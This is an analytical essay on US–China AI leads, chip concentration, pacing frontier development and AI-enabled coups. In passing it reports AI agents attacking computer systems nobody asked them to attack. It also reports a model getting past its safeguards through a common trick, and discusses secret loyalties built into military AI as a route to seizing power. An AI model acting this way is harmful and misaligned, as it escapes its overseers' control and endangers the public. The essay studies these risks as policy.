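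A government acting alone can concentrate its country's chips in one project. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, while DeepSeek had barely 1% and Google about 15%. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its share, or 10% of the world's total, into a single project. Google then has 1.5 times as many chips as the leading Chinese project instead of 15 times as many, which corresponds to a Chinese lag of two months instead of 13.

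In the scenario, this concentration starts in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027. The new project would then need time to train its models. The United States could also pool its own compute. If it pooled two-thirds of its 75% share, its advantage would be five to one and the lag would be about eight months. Pooling also gives saboteurs fewer but more valuable targets.

Making more chips at home would take China much longer. AI Futures Project thinks China might produce significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American controls remain leaky, or in the late 2030s if the United States tightens them. Either date would be too late to counter a lead of two years or less that begins now.

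### Responding within 6, 12 or 24 months

These are rough judgements about what a follower like China could achieve before a lead of each length ran out.

| Response | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing nuclear weapons | Deter now | Deter, with more decoys and movement | Probably still deter |
| Covert cyber sabotage or theft | Possible if spies already have access | Likely to cause some delay or narrow the gap | Possible, but against better defences |
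| Bombing data centres | Possible, at the risk of nuclear war | Same | Same |
| Cutting off new chips | Little effect | Some effect | Large effect if the follower keeps its own supply |
| Alliance against the leader | Mostly promises and shared models | Some shared chips | Possible, if fear of the leader is strong |
| Pooling chips in one project | Can begin | Largely complete | Complete, with new models |
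| New domestic chip industry | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

A follower facing a six-month lead has to rely mainly on weapons, spies and plans it already has. The leader has little time too. According to Graylin, approving an AI model for secret American military work can take over a year, and American forces reportedly planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A leader could skip the approval process to save time, but it would then rely on an untested model for an attack it could not rehearse.

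A 24-month lead gives followers more time, but it is also a much larger lead. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a leader six months ahead has about 3.5 times as much as its followers, and one 24 months ahead has 144 times as much. If AI research accelerates, even a six-month lead could mean a larger gap than that. Diplomacy and chip factories would not speed up nearly as much, so followers would have to depend more on their nuclear weapons.

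Rival leaders may not wait to find out whether their nuclear weapons are still safe from a disarming strike. They could launch on the first warning of an attack, let junior officers decide when to fire, or keep more missiles moving on the roads. Each of these measures makes a disarming strike harder, but Winter-Levy and Pimpale both warn that they also make an accidental or mistaken war more likely.

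## What this means for keeping chips in few hands

Export controls and other policies that keep advanced chips in few hands lengthen the owners' lead, which can be good or bad for everyone else. A developer that is a year ahead can hold a model back for months to look for dangerous behaviour without being overtaken. It can also use the year to gain power over people who don't have comparable AI. A lead that lasts only a few weeks is usually not much use for either purpose.

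Much therefore depends on whether others can check a holder of the chips. To do that, they must be able to find out what it is doing with its AI and make it stop, as courts, regulators and competitors can sometimes do to a company.

| Lead | Holder | What concentrated chips would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Durable | Checked | Time for safety work, under rules that others can enforce. Foreigners still depend on the holder's courts and voters. |
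| Durable | Unchecked | Lasting power, with nobody able to correct mistakes or abuses. |
| Brief | Checked | A few months to test models and repair software, then a close race again. |
| Brief | Unchecked | Little time for safety, and a strong reason to seize something lasting before the lead ends. |

Supporters of concentration usually have in mind a durable lead under democratic control, while opponents usually have in mind the same lead without that control. Both could be right about the same project at different times. A government or company that starts out answerable to others might use its AI to escape their control, and a longer lead gives it more opportunities to do so.

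### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, prevents Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models remain only a few months behind. China adopts them in its economy and army faster than America does, and sells cheap AI services to much of the world.

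Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. By its count, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also expects talks with China about AI safety to go better if America is far ahead.

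The last point is doubtful. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects to be dominated might agree to safety rules because its position is weak, but it might also turn to sabotage.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of AI models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, although it doesn't make them wrong.

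The lead of 12 to 24 months looks optimistic. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that advantage equals a lead of a little under 12 months, and only if followers can no longer save compute by copying. If distillation still cut the compute they needed to a third, the lead would be about six months. A 24-month lead would require 144 times as much compute, or AI that sped up American research much more than Chinese research. Anthropic does expect something like the latter.

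Graylin doubts that withholding chips can maintain a gap at all, because by his estimate the gap shrank while the United States was tightening its controls. That isn't strong evidence, since the gap might have shrunk faster without the controls, and Epoch AI's index doesn't show it declining steadily.

Graylin and Anthropic agree that the competition has no end point, which makes concentrating chips harder to justify as a temporary measure. If the leader can never safely give up its lead, the chips have to stay in few hands indefinitely, and the checks on whoever holds them have to last just as long.

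### Pacing the frontier

Even a large lead over China wouldn't protect American companies from competition with one another. If OpenAI or Anthropic delayed a model by six months, the other would probably overtake it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies slow down together. Each company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to terms that could be verified. Amodei warns that some kinds of cooperation between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

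Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should advance because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that if slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, researchers could use the time to make dangerous failures much less likely. He considers earlier calls for a pause premature because researchers couldn't have learned much about such failures from the weaker models of 2023.

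In September, Amodei wanted to gain a year or two, the same length as the lead Anthropic had hoped for in May. If the followers kept up their pace, American companies would have to use up the whole lead to gain that much time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei asks for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

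The 14 days set Anthropic back by less than two weeks, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Postponing training by six weeks is a larger setback, since its closest rivals are about two months away. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would do little harm, or that the law Amodei wants would also bind competitors.

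Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If that is true, a leader that slows down should slow the others as well.

### The gap if the leader slowed down

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

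Suppose half of the follower's progress is its own and half depends on the leader's progress. If the leader stops for a month, the follower advances by only half a month. A leader seven months ahead could then stop for 14 months before the follower caught up, or go at half speed for 28 months, losing the same 14 months of progress. In general, the longest the leader can delay before the follower catches up is its lead divided by the share of the follower's progress that doesn't depend on the leader.

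| Share of progress that is the follower's own | Delay affordable with a 7-month lead | With a 12-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 48 months | 96 months |

If the share is half or less, American companies could gain the extra year Amodei wants without a larger lead than they have now, which would weaken the case for concentrating chips further. But nobody knows the share. *America First*, an article on open models, quotes researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much various factors contributed to Kimi K3. The article infers that slowing American AI would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too, but admits that Leech might not be confident in the numbers.

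The table is also too favourable to the leader, because some of what China gets from the United States doesn't depend on how fast American companies progress. A smuggled chip works just as well when those companies slow down, and a researcher who has returned to China keeps what they learned. Only tighter controls would reduce the supply of chips. Distillation and help from American models do depend on American progress, but they would not stop at once, because a follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's work to copy.

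The follower might also work harder. China's government could put more money and chips into a single project if it saw a real chance to take the lead. A slowdown would therefore be safest if the leader could monitor the gap and speed up again when necessary, but a leader with that option also has an excuse to speed up whenever going slowly becomes burdensome.

tilmanr and Schaeffer want distillation to get particular attention because it may contribute a lot and seems relatively easy to curb. Curbing it would widen the gap, but it would also make the follower more independent. Whatever progress remained would be mostly its own, and would continue however much American companies slowed down.

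tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to pace themselves even without a deal with China. Daniel Kokotajlo has come to a similar view about the order of events. In *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything), almost nothing important happens before the United States and China reach an agreement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he might regret this. He now thinks serious domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely.

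### Taking over one's own country

A group that wants to seize power in its own country has to defeat or get around its colleagues, the courts, the legislature and the army. It doesn't have to overcome foreign nuclear weapons, and it needs to be ahead of foreign developers only if those developers would help those opponents.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how this could happen. Rulers have always needed people to fight for them, run their offices and keep the economy going, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners failed after three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI that could do the same work might never refuse. Anthropic's May paper makes this argument about the Chinese government, but *AI-Enabled Coups* also applies it to established democracies.

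Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of the report, describes three dangers. The head of a company or government could replace staff with AI loyal only to that person. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI that appears to serve everyone. An army's AI, for instance, could obey its commanders until the day of the coup. And a few people could have sole access to AI better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

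The usual coup, in which part of the army turns on the government, is only one possible result. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, also discusses private groups that build their own armed forces and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

A lead of a few months, though too short to dominate the world, might be enough for any group already close to power to take over its own country and rule it for decades. Once it controlled the state, it could confiscate its opponents' chips, forbid anyone else to run powerful models and use AI to watch for dissent. If its AI later fell behind China's, that would not give its citizens a way to remove it. The country's nuclear weapons would protect the new rulers from invasion.

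All this would require several things at once:

1. The AI would have to be better than top human experts at the tasks that matter for seizing power.
2. Nobody else in the country could have AI good enough to detect the plot or help resist it.
3. The AI would have to obey the plotters, even against the law and its developer's published rules.
4. It would have to control enough weapons, networks or government work for the plotters to do without people who might refuse.
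5. The plotters would have to win before other people understood what was happening.

The second condition does not hold now, because OpenAI and Anthropic are evenly matched. A government threatened by a plot inside one company could turn to the other. Unreleased models weaken this protection, since a plotter might use them against opponents who had only the public versions.

The third condition is also uncertain. Plotters would find it hard to rely on agents that attack systems nobody asked them to attack, because they couldn't be sure what the agents would do next. Better alignment would remove this obstacle, unless developers trained the AI to refuse unlawful orders from its own controllers.

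Armies still consist mostly of people, so a company's leaders would have trouble meeting the fourth condition. They would need factories and months of visible work to build their own armed force. Kokotajlo suggests a less visible route, in which a chief executive with obedient superintelligences might "puppet the United States government". That may be possible with AI much better than today's, but only if the company's rivals were far behind.

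Employees could also expose a plot. According to Kokotajlo, 1,000 people at AI companies signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI down. People willing to sign it might also report an illegal project. But as AI does more of the work, a plotter has fewer employees to deceive.

An elected leader who dismantles checks from within would need the least help from AI. They already command the army, can give most orders lawfully and don't have to finish within days. Elected leaders have done this without any AI, so a lead in AI would make an existing danger worse. A government that ran its country's only frontier project would also meet the second condition from the start. Over the next few years, a brief lead seems more likely to become lasting power this way than through a coup by a company.

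### Who can stop the holder

The American government has shown in its dispute with Anthropic that it can put heavy pressure on a company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can cost a company military business.

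Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won one ruling so far. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

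A company with some of the best AI in the world therefore had to argue its case in court like any other supplier. This counts against the idea that a few months' lead puts a company beyond the state's reach. But Anthropic was trying to limit what the state could do with AI, and the appeals court's reasoning makes that harder. A developer that can stop the army from misusing a model can also interfere with the army's lawful use of it.

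The Pentagon's concern has a basis. A developer that can influence the army's AI might also be able to give it a secret loyalty, one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe. But if the army removes the developer's influence completely, the people who command the army have one fewer party that can refuse them, so sole control is not safe with either the company or the government.

The California ruling shows that courts can sometimes restrain the state as well. But a court has no army, so it relies on officials to carry out its decisions. That has worked as long as enough officials felt bound by the law. An AI that did their work would provide the same protection only if its developers had trained it to obey court orders over the orders of the people in charge, and if somebody outside the government could check this.

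Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of this checking at companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic is winning that race. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would partly meet this objection if it became law, but it would give control of the penalties to the government, one of the parties that most needs checking.

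Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Each independent supplier needs enough chips to train and run frontier models, so this last recommendation limits how far a country can concentrate its own chips.

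Export controls and a single national project both keep chips in few hands, but export controls can leave America's chips divided among several companies that watch and compete with one another, while a national project would combine them. Parrack's figure for individual labs gives the leader an advantage over China of 3.5 to one. If combining the chips raised that to nine to one, the lead would grow from about six months to between ten and 11 months. The country would gain four or five months over its foreign rival but lose the independent developers who could have helped resist an abuse of power at home. An emergency might justify that trade-off, but only if courts, legislators and outside experts could inspect the project from its first day, before the people running it had AI that nobody else could match.
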